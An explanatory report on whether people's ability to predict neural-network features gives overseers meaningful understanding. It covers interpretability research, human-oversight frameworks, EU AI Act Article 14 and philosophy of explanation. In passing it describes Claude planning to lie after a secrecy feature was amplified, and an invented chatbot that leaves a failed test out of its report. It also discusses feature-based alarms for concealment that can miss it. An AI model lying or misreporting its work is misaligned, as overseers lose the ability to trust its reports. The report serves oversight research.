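# Human simulatability of model components as a criterion for meaningful oversight

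## What does it mean to simulate a part of an AI model?

Simulatability is how accurately someone can predict what an AI model, or a component of it, will do on new inputs. A component is any part of a neural network that researchers can study by itself. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks turn inputs into outputs, often consider a component understood once a person can predict when it becomes active. Whether that understanding would help anyone oversee an AI system depends a good deal on what the person is predicting.

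### Neurons and their activations

A neural network is a long calculation. Its input, whether text or an image, enters as a list of numbers. A neuron, the smallest unit of the calculation, multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and passes on the total. In many networks, it replaces a negative total with zero first. The number it passes on is its activation for that input. A neuron is active, or fires, when its activation is clearly above zero. Many neurons side by side make a layer, and the output of one layer feeds the next. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, works on tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The model adds one token to the text and repeats the calculation, so every neuron has a separate activation at every token.

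A training algorithm adjusts a network's weights little by little until the network's predictions fit its training data, so a developer can have every weight on file and no idea what most of them are for. This is true even though researchers have extensive access to the network. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that they can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any neuron, and try any input they like.

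Going through a model's neurons one at a time and noting what activates each one works badly, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In Inception v1, an older image-recognition network, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. An observer who sees this neuron fire can't tell from that alone which of these is present.

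The most popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored the idea in tiny networks, one of which had to represent five input features in two dimensions. Superposition is most useful when each concept is rare, because concepts that share neurons then seldom interfere with each other. But Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation that superposition cannot be the only cause. Suppose a network has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of input, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the network gets that kind right and has to guess among three tokens for the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two kinds, the network always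 guesses between two tokens, and the loss drops to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the ambiguous neuron even though nothing is in superposition. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, list random noise during training as another possible cause. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still count superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

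### How a feature gets its label

Whatever the cause, researchers went looking for better units than neurons. The unit they settled on is the feature: a direction in a network's internal activity that they take to stand for one concept. A direction here is a fixed recipe, such as a lot of one neuron, a little of another and less than usual of a third. To find these recipes they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first network's activity as a few active features out of many thousands. In symbols,

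x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where x is the list of neuron activations at one token, b is a constant, each d is the direction of a feature, and each f is that feature's activation, which is zero or positive. One half of the autoencoder computes the f's from x, and the other half rebuilds x from the f's. Training penalises two things, the error in the rebuilt x and the total size of the f's. The second penalty pushes most features to zero at any given token, and the hope is that the few left over correspond to things a person would recognise.

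Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in this way. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, and extracted up to about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active at an average token. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activity, and roughly 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports a more worrying result for OpenAI's GPT-4. When the reconstruction replaced the real activity, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so someone who understood every feature would still be missing a good part of the network.

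An autoencoder outputs only numbers, so a person or an AI model has to label each feature with a short description of what it responds to. They collect the passages on which the feature fires most strongly and look for what those passages have in common. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, including the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and is labeled accordingly. Most features are less clear-cut. Sharkey and colleagues warn that strongly activating passages often suggest a plausible label even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. A label is therefore a guess at first and has to be tested.

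### Simulating the whole and simulating the parts

The test researchers use comes from an older discussion of what makes a model transparent. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three meanings of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model and work through every calculation from input to prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, in which one node might be described as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, will arrive at a single solution, but no one can guarantee this for deep neural networks.

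No large language model is close to simulatable in Lipton's sense, and Lipton doubted that even linear models and decision trees qualify once they grow large enough. Component simulatability is a compromise that requires a person to be able to simulate the model's individual parts, which are the focus of decomposability, rather than the whole model. For example, almost anyone can say whether a given sentence should activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

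Simulating a model's parts shows less than simulating the whole. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats Lipton's levels as nested, so a simulatable model is also decomposable. But a person might be able to predict every feature separately without knowing how they combine. "Simulate" also has a weaker meaning here. Lipton's simulator carries out the model's own calculation, whereas a person with a label just reads the sentence and judges whether it is about the bridge. The prediction may be right, but the way the person reached it need not resemble anything in the network.

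This weaker sense is the usual one today, and it comes largely from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which proposed two tasks for testing explanations on people. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, including its mistakes. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what would need to change for the model to give a particular different output. The paper allowed for "related variants", and one of them became common. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) showed people a changed input and asked them to predict the model's output for it, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines counterfactual simulation the same way. Both tasks can also be applied to components. In forward simulation, a simulator (the person or AI model making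 the predictions) reads a label and a sentence and predicts the component's activation. In counterfactual simulation, the simulator sees the sentence and its activation and predicts how the activation will change when somebody edits the sentence.

### Three things to predict about one feature

So far we have only considered predicting when a component is active. A person might also want to predict what happens when somebody changes the component, or what the whole model will output. These predictions are easy to confuse because the same label seems to work for all three.

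A person can predict when a neuron fires without knowing what it does. OpenAI, which published automatically written explanations of neurons in 2023, gives the example of a hypothetical neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron could be preparing the network to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. Someone with the label "full stops" could predict its activations perfectly in either case. Bricken and colleagues therefore separately require that people can interpret the downstream effects of a useful set of features, and that these effects fit the conditions under which the features fire.

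A feature's label sometimes predicts both when the feature fires and how it affects the model's output. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature that fires on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, on division by zero and on other bugs, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. Those observations supported the label "code error" but didn't show whether the feature influenced what the model writes. The researchers then held the feature at three times its highest observed activation while the model read correct code, and the model produced an error message for a bug that wasn't there. When they forced the feature strongly negative on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the fault. The label fit these effects too, but showing this took a second experiment.

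The output of the whole model is even harder to simulate, because many features contribute to it and the most active ones may not be the most influential. For the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", the same researchers compared the ten most active features with the ten whose removal most shifted the model away from the right answer, Sacramento. Only three features were on both lists. A feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, was among the five most influential but ranked 70th by activity. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, so the exact numbers shouldn't be given much weight.

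An invented example helps distinguish the three predictions. Suppose a chatbot contains a feature labeled "the speaker is hiding something". Claude 3 Sonnet has a similar real feature, labeled "secrecy or discreetness".

A simulator reads new text and predicts when the feature is active. If a boy tells his mother that he has finished his homework while he pushes the blank exercise book under the bed, the feature should be active. If an editor changes the story so that the boy shows her the blank book, the activation should fall. Most people would probably do well at this.

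Predicting the effect of changing the feature is a separate task. Suppose a researcher holds the feature at five times its usual maximum while the chatbot answers a customer who wants a refund. The chatbot might start telling stories about people with secrets, accuse the customer of concealing something, or conceal something itself. The label is compatible with all three. When the researchers did this to the real secrecy feature, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. It is also unclear what silencing the feature would do. The chatbot might become more candid, or it might only become worse at spotting evasive people in the text it reads.

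A person could also try to predict the output of the whole model when nobody intervenes on it. Suppose the chatbot has written a program that failed one of its tests, and the user asks how things went. An overseer wants to know whether the chatbot will mention the failed test, but the feature's activity may not reveal this. The feature could be active because the user has been talking about spy novels, in which case the answer may be honest. It could also be inactive while the chatbot leaves out the failure, if the omission comes from other features or from network activity that the autoencoder never captured. Templeton and colleagues similarly warn, about the deception features they found, that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. So a label that has passed a test on stories about homework may or may not help the overseer.

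### Sufficient, necessary or merely useful

The claim that simulatability amounts to the understanding needed for oversight can mean at least three things. "Understanding" here means whatever lets a person anticipate a system's behaviour, detect its failures, diagnose their cause and intervene with a known effect.

1. Simulatability is sufficient. Someone who can accurately predict a model's components has the understanding that oversight needs.
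2. Simulatability is necessary. Someone who cannot predict the components lacks that understanding, however much else they know about the model.
3. Simulatability is useful evidence. Accurate predictions make it more likely that the person has the understanding, though they don't guarantee it.

The sufficiency claim is false if an overseer can predict the hiding feature without error and still cannot tell whether the chatbot will admit the failed test. The necessity claim is weakened if somebody oversees a model well while knowing nothing about its features, for example by running good tests on its outputs. The evidential claim is the most modest and the hardest to refute, because it fails only if people who predict components well are no better at oversight than people who don't.

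It is not hard to see why researchers like the criterion anyway. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that much work on interpretability relied on a standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and prediction offers a way out, because a prediction can be wrong. A researcher can write fresh sentences, record the activations and compare them with what the label led people to expect. The comparison yields a number, which makes it possible to rank labels and the methods that produce them. With an AI model in place of the human simulator it is also cheap enough to run in bulk, and OpenAI scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. Sharkey and colleagues go as far as building prediction into the meaning of the word: to understand a network's decision-making is to be able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve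 other practical goals with it. (That definition concerns the behaviour of the network, which is more than the activations of its parts.)

The criterion also offers some protection against explanations that merely sound right. Sharkey and colleagues concede that researchers have regularly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. They cite an experiment on BERT, a 2018 language model, in which people looked at the texts that most strongly activated a given direction and wrote down what it seemed to mean. Their answers differed dramatically depending on which collection the texts came from. Each answer would have looked convincing by itself, but asking people to use it to predict activations on texts from a different collection is a simple way to catch the ones that don't generalize.

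## What must a person understand in order to oversee an AI system?

Someone who can predict when a feature fires knows something about one part of a network, but an overseer may or may not need this knowledge. Most people who write about human oversight start from its purpose and never discuss neurons or features.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence how the system operates or what effects it has. They use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

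- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button. For a system that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard its recommendations. A broken stop button gives nobody causal power.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it.
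- Self-control: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars all day while nothing happens may be unable to keep paying attention.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees an admissions system could use the power to override it to push down applicants of colour.

A person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk, so Sterz and colleagues summarize effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. These conditions all come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the system.

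Only epistemic access is about understanding. A person who could predict every feature of a chatbot but had no way to stop or correct it could only watch things go wrong. So simulatability can't be sufficient for oversight as a whole, and the only sufficiency claim worth discussing is that it is sufficient for epistemic access.

Sterz and colleagues write that epistemic access may involve knowing what the system is doing and what state it is in, the possible risks and benefits, the available ways to influence the system, the effects each would have, and which of these effects would be best. Overseers may still be unsure or even ignorant about parts of their situation, as long as they know enough to reduce the risk. This gives some reason to doubt that simulatability is necessary. If a factory robot is about to injure a worker, the overseer needs to see this and to know that the red button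 stops the robot, but does not need to know anything about the robot's neural network.

### Oversight as a loop

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes what overseers who meet these conditions do. Its framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, and combines work from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It treats oversight as a loop in which overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide whether to act, and intervene if they think it necessary. The intervention changes the system or its surroundings, and the overseers then monitor the result.

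People can oversee an AI system at several levels. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who corrects the tool's report on one patient is doing real-time oversight. A developer who notices over many scans that the tool is getting worse, and retrains it, is doing systemic oversight. A compliance officer who reads patient reports and orders the retraining is doing compliance oversight. Knowledge of the model's components would probably be most useful to the developer. It would probably help the radiologist less, because radiologists have many scans to read and already know what bleeding looks like.

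Gaube and colleagues compare monitoring to a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until there is enough evidence to act. The relevant cues have to be available in time, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. Their examples include outputs that deviate from the expected distribution, valid estimates of the model's confidence, and signs that the system is operating in conditions unlike its training. The activation of a feature could be another cue. To catch the chatbot that leaves out a failed test, the overseer would need to have the activation of a relevant feature on the screen, notice that it is high, and know what this means. A good label helps only with the interpretation, and only if the feature responds to something related to what the chatbot is about to write.

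Gaube and colleagues caution that explainability and transparency do not guarantee meaningful understanding or reliable intervention. They also point out that people are badly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, a problem that understanding the system will not fix.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns some of this into a legal duty, though only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use. The provider has to supply the system in a way that enables the overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

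- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the available interpretation tools
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
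- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The law therefore requires overseers to understand a system's capacities, limitations and outputs. Article 14 does not mention the parts of a model. A provider could presumably comply by giving overseers good documentation and test results, even if nobody knew what any individual neuron did. Interpretability might help, but the wording does not require it.

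None of these duties applies yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems without changing the wording of Article 14. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product-safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), noted in December 2025 that the European standard on human oversight was still in development. It therefore remains unclear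 how much an overseer will have to know in practice to count as properly understanding a system.

### Four oversight tasks

Together, the two frameworks and the law imply at least four tasks for the overseer: anticipating a system's behaviour, detecting its failures, diagnosing their cause, and intervening with a known effect. None of these sources divides the overseer's work by the knowledge it requires. This report uses the division to judge simulatability; it is not an established classification, and it covers only epistemic access.

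Anticipating behaviour means knowing what the system is likely to do and where it is likely to fail. Article 14 requires this in its reference to capacities and limitations. The article also covers foreseeable misuse, so the overseer has to consider unusual situations as well as routine ones. The overseer needs to know roughly which kinds of situation lead to which kinds of behaviour. For example, an overseer of the chatbot might know that it tends to leave out failed tests when the user sounds impatient.

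To detect a failure, an overseer must notice that something is going wrong on a particular occasion. They need to know what a correct output would look like, or which cues accompany an incorrect one. Someone who can anticipate failures will detect them more easily. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists, in four groups of three, 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each. Participants often checked every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out the AI's strengths and weaknesses and then look for undeserved points where it was weak. They also wanted more insight into how the AI reached its decisions. With so few participants, the study is better evidence of what overseers want than of what would make them more accurate.

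Diagnosis has the least direct support in the sources. An overseer can often do without it, as when a radiologist corrects a false alarm without knowing why the tool raised it. But in the framework of Gaube and colleagues, developers have to choose between recalibrating, redesigning and retraining a system, and the right choice depends on what went wrong. The chatbot might leave out the failed test because it learned in training that users reward good news, because it misread the test log, or because it was keeping its answer short. Each cause needs a different repair, so the developer has to know which earlier step caused the omission.

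To intervene with a known effect, an overseer has to know what an action will change and what it will leave alone. This requirement comes from Sterz and colleagues, who describe an overseer as knowing which effects will result from possible interventions. The knowledge required varies with the intervention. Anyone can learn what a stop button does, but it is much harder to know how silencing one of a chatbot's many thousands of features will change its answers.

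### Hempel's thesis and the barometer

All four tasks involve prediction of some sort, so it would be convenient if predicting a system and understanding it were the same thing. The best-known defence of something close to this view is by Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *The Logic of Explanation*. In their account, an explanation is an argument with the form

C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ  
L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ  
therefore E

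where the C's describe particular circumstances, the L's are general laws, and E describes the event that needs explaining. E has to follow logically from the rest, the laws have to be required for the derivation, and all the statements have to be true and open to empirical test.

Their first example is a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises. The C's include the facts that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that it is in hot water. The L's include laws about heat conduction and about how much glass and mercury expand. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury, so the column falls. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands considerably more than glass, and the column rises.

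The same argument would have allowed someone to predict the drop. It is an explanation if someone supplies the conditions and laws after the event, and a prediction if someone derives the event from them in advance. Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. They regard "The car overturned because a tyre burst" as incomplete, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. They thought explanation was important because this predictive power lets people anticipate events and, to some extent, control them, which is much what an overseer wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* describes Hempel's later view that an explanation provides understanding by showing that the event was to be expected.

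Two standard counterexamples have persuaded most philosophers to reject the claim that every good prediction could serve as an explanation. That claim, rather than the converse requirement that every good explanation could have been a prediction, would support simulatability as a criterion of understanding.

When a barometer's reading falls sharply, a storm usually follows, so a person can predict storms by watching the needle. But the falling needle does not explain the storm. A drop in air pressure causes both, so holding the needle in place would not prevent the storm.

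The other involves a flagpole. A pole of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan θ when the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon. With the sun at 30 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow about 17.3 metres long. The pole's height, the sun's position and the fact that light travels in straight lines explain the shadow's length. One can also derive the pole's height from the shadow's length. This derivation has the same form and is just as accurate, but nobody thinks the pole is 10 metres high because of its shadow.

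Both problems can arise with components. A feature might be like a barometer for dishonest answers if something else in the network causes both its activity and the dishonesty. An overseer could use the feature as an alarm, but suppressing it would not prevent the dishonesty. A feature might also be like a shadow if it merely reflects a decision the network has already made elsewhere. Someone who predicts a feature's activations perfectly could be in either situation without knowing it. Some useful oversight is still possible without an explanation, because an overseer who only wants to know when an answer is likely to be dishonest doesn't need to understand the cause.

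### What if things had been different?

The philosopher James Woodward proposed an account in 2003 that deals with both counterexamples. On his view, understanding why something happened means being able to say what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who understands storms knows that a change in air pressure would have made a difference to the storm, but that moving the barometer's needle would not. Likewise, a taller pole would have cast a longer shadow, but shortening the shadow with a second lamp would not change the pole. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) apply this view to neural networks in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. On their account, an explanation identifies the factors that made a difference to the outcome, answers "what if things had been different" questions, and allows some control over the outcome, at least in principle.

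Two small circuits that Geiger and colleagues describe for another purpose illustrate what this means for components. Both circuits take four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each either 0 or 1. In the first circuit, a gate B₁ outputs 1 if A₁ and A₂ match, a gate B₂ outputs 1 if A₃ and A₄ match, and the final output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ match. In the second circuit, a gate D₁ also outputs 1 if A₁ and A₂ match, but a gate D₂ computes the whole answer directly from the four inputs, and C copies D₂.

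The circuits have the same final output for all 16 possible inputs, and B₁ and D₁ have the same activation for all of them. The label "fires when the first two inputs match" would therefore predict either gate's activations perfectly. When the inputs are 1, 1, 0, 1, B₁ and D₁ are both 1, and both circuits output 0. Forcing B₁ to 0 makes it match B₂, which is also 0, and the output changes to 1. Forcing D₁ to 0 leaves the output the same, because nothing else in that circuit depends on D₁. This single intervention shows which of the two gates a person is looking at, which even perfect predictions of activations can't do.

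Geiger and colleagues also give an exact standard for when a simple description captures how a complicated system works. Let L be the system, such as a neural network, and let H be the description. They require that

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i in some chosen set. Run(Lᵢ) is the state that the network ends up in after the intervention, τ translates this state into the terms of the description, and ω(i) is the matching change to the description. In other words, a person who changes the network and then describes the result should get the same answer as a person who changes the description and works out what follows. A list of feature labels can't meet this standard on its own, however accurate the labels are. It includes no rule for how one feature affects another, so there is nothing to run.

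### Seeing what follows without calculating

Another philosophical account comes much closer to simulatability. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed in 2005 that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without performing exact calculations. For example, a person who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see, without solving any equations, that heating it in a closed container raises the pressure. The molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often.

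A person who reads a sentence and judges whether it should activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature is doing something very similar. The judgment is qualitative and requires no calculation, unlike simulation in Lipton's sense. De Regt and Dieks also make a theory's intelligibility depend on the skills of its users. The same is true of component labels, since a label such as "off-by-one error in a loop" would help a programmer but not most compliance officers.

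If their account is right, people who can simulate a component have a kind of understanding that is more than mere prediction. But they understand the theory expressed by the label, which may be wrong or have very little content. Testing the label against recorded activations can show that the theory is wrong, but it doesn't help if the theory has too little content. The molecular theory lets us predict what happens when we heat a gas, compress it or add more of it, while the label "full stops" lets us predict only when a neuron fires.

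### Recent arguments that prediction is not enough

Several papers from 2026 also distinguish prediction from understanding in the context of neural networks. They are mostly about whether AI systems understand the world, or whether scientists understand the models they use, so applying their arguments to overseers requires some care. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) contrasts prediction with insight, which it ties to explanations that people can reuse as theories of how the world works. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats prediction as necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. It warns that tests on data similar to a model's training data may not reveal whether successful prediction rests on anything deeper. Similarly, testing how well a person predicts a component on familiar kinds of text may not reveal whether that person understands it.

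*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) distinguishes functional from explanatory understanding. Someone with functional understanding knows what a thing is supposed to do but not how it does it. Most people understand their fridge this way, which is enough to keep milk cold but not to repair the fridge. A component label often provides even less, since it may not specify what the component is for.

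In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) ask why people distinguish understanding from good performance. They answer that people constantly have to decide whom to trust, but usually see only a small sample of someone's past performance, often under routine conditions. Signs of understanding are a shortcut because they suggest that a person's competence will hold up in unfamiliar conditions.

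Queloz and Beckmann (2026) explain in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* why a longer track record would not solve the problem. They imagine a doctor who consults an AI model about a puzzling case. The model scores 95% on a benchmark of medical diagnosis, but it may have done so with shortcuts that fail on this patient. The doctor could check how the model did on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the causes of the disease, which she hoped to learn from the model. An overseer who relies on a label's past score has the same difficulty with a new input. The score is informative if the input resembles the test cases in the ways that matter to the component, but the overseer may not know what those ways are.

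Queloz and Beckmann argue that in people, the abilities to explain, predict, diagnose and control something tend to come together, so success at one is reasonable evidence of the others. This supports the evidential version of the claim, that simulatability makes understanding more likely. If they are right, a developer who predicts a component well probably knows other useful things about it. But they do not think the inference is safe for large language models, whose answers come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality. When an AI model acts as the simulator, as it did for the neurons of GPT-2, a good score is therefore weaker evidence that the simulator could also diagnose a failure, and weaker still as evidence about the human who reads the label afterwards.

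### The case for prediction

Some researchers doubt that understanding offers anything beyond prediction. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) traces this attitude to two founders of modern machine learning. Leo Breiman, who invented random forests, contrasted algorithmic modelling with traditional statistics. Vladimir Vapnik, who co-created support vector machines, held that the important goal is prediction on new data. The paper itself concludes that opacity reduces scientists' control only for a narrow set of goals, provided they can check that the predictions meet the standards of their field. By analogy, an overseer who can reliably tell when a system will fail may not need to know why it fails.

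A better argument for prediction is that it provides evidence of understanding, which can't be observed directly. Overseers' own opinions are a poor guide, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand things, and a fluent explanation may be memorised. That leaves asking overseers questions whose answers could turn out to be wrong, and such answers are predictions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes roughly this position. In the interpretability research it describes, researchers form hypotheses about a model's mechanisms that predict future failures, and the success or failure of those predictions is evidence for or against the researchers' understanding.

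The barometer and flagpole examples don't refute this argument. Someone who thinks the barometer's needle causes storms will wrongly predict that holding the needle up prevents rain. Someone who thinks the shadow explains the flagpole will wrongly predict what happens to the pole when a cloud passes. In each example, the person's lack of understanding leads to a false prediction, but about a different kind of case from those they had predicted correctly. The same is true of the two circuits. A person who knows that D₁ has no effect on the output can show it by correctly predicting what happens when somebody changes D₁.

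In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that a system understands some property of its target if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the target, and supports reliable prediction. Luck and memorisation don't count, so a lookup table of past activations would not amount to understanding a neuron, even if every entry were correct. The definition is deliberately thin, and Freeborn does not claim that it is sufficient for the strongest kinds of scientific understanding.

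For the same reason, it matters when a person makes the prediction. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) revives a distinction between predicting data and accommodating them, which means fitting an account to data that are already known. William Whewell and John Stuart Mill disagreed about the merits of the two in the 1840s. A researcher who labels a feature after looking at its strongest activations has only accommodated those activations. The label begins to have support when someone can use it to predict the feature's activations on passages the researcher did not use to write it.

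The argument from evidence is convincing, but it gives limited support to simulatability as researchers usually measure it. If tested predictions are the only evidence of understanding, the tests have to include predictions that a person without understanding would get wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* accepts this, since it requires a predictive interpretation to specify what would happen under counterfactual conditions. Scores for predicting activations on ordinary text don't cover these counterfactual predictions.

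### Which predictions each task needs

The disagreement between the two sides matters less for oversight than it first appears, because both can agree that an overseer has to get certain predictions right. The useful question is which ones. Predictions can be about ordinary inputs, which resemble those the overseer or the author of a label has already seen, about unfamiliar inputs, or about interventions, in which somebody deliberately changes an input or a component to see what happens.

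| Task | Ordinary inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipate behaviour | Needed | Needed | Only if somebody plans to change the system |
| Detect failures | Needed | Needed to know when a warning sign stops working | Not needed |
| Diagnose the cause | Helpful for finding suspects | Helpful for finding suspects | Needed |
| Intervene with a known effect | Needed to know what the system does otherwise | Needed to foresee side effects | Needed |

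An overseer most needs to anticipate how a system will behave on unfamiliar inputs. An overseer can learn how a chatbot handles routine requests by watching it, with little need for a theory. Cases that nobody has tried, such as a new form of misuse, are harder. The overseer also has to predict the behaviour of the whole system, not only that of its features.

If a feature is reliably active when the chatbot conceals something, an overseer can use it to detect concealment, whether or not the feature contributes to it. Simulatability is probably most likely to be directly useful here, because someone who can predict when the feature should fire can also recognise a false alarm, such as one set off by a conversation about spy novels. But the correlation can break down when the inputs change. An alarm that worked on customer-service conversations may miss concealment when the same chatbot starts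 writing code.

Diagnosis requires predicting the effects of interventions, because a developer with several possible causes has to find the one that made the difference. The developer might remove the impatient remark from the user's message and see whether the chatbot now mentions the failed test, or turn off a feature and see whether the answer changes. Experiments in which people predict how an activation will respond to an edited sentence cover part of this, because they test whether a person knows what the component responds to. But they could not distinguish B₁ from D₁, which would respond identically to every edit.

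How much an overseer needs to predict before intervening depends on how precise the intervention is. An overseer can know that a stop button will halt the system without knowing anything about the model, although halting it may cause other problems. Silencing a feature is more selective. Before silencing a feature associated with hiding information, the overseer would have to predict whether the model would become more candid and what else would change, including in conversations unlike any that the developers tried.

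## Do explanations help people predict a model and catch its errors?

An overseer mostly needs to predict whole systems, and many experiments have measured how well people can do this. Participants typically see some of a model's inputs and outputs, and some participants also see explanations, such as a list of the words that mattered most, a heatmap over an image, or a few sentences of text. They then predict the model's output on other inputs. An explanation counts as useful if people predict better with it than without it. Only a few of these experiments also test whether people notice the model's mistakes, and their results are less encouraging.

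### Explanations of text, tables and images

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal asked 32 undergraduates with some background in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of two small neural networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples of the network's behaviour and predicted its output on up to 32 new inputs. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, the student predicted the output for an edited input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. The networks were wrong on half of the test inputs, so students could not do well by giving the correct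 answer.

Without explanations, the students were right about 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on census data. The table shows the change in their accuracy with explanations, in percentage points, first by type of data and then by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: weights for the most influential words or data fields | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
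| Anchor: a rule that nearly always leads to this output | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype: the most similar known case | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary: a series of small edits that flips the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite: all four together | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only those for LIME on census data and prototypes in the counterfactual test are statistically significant. Even these two deserve some caution, because about one of the table's 20 comparisons would pass the usual threshold by luck if no explanation worked. Some of the other methods may still help a little, since most of the margins of error, at around nine or ten points, were too wide to rule out small effects.

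In one failure, the review network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor explained that the review contained the word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the output became negative. The word "bittersweet" may have been sufficient for a positive output, but the student had to predict the output for a review without it, and Anchor's rule did not cover that case.

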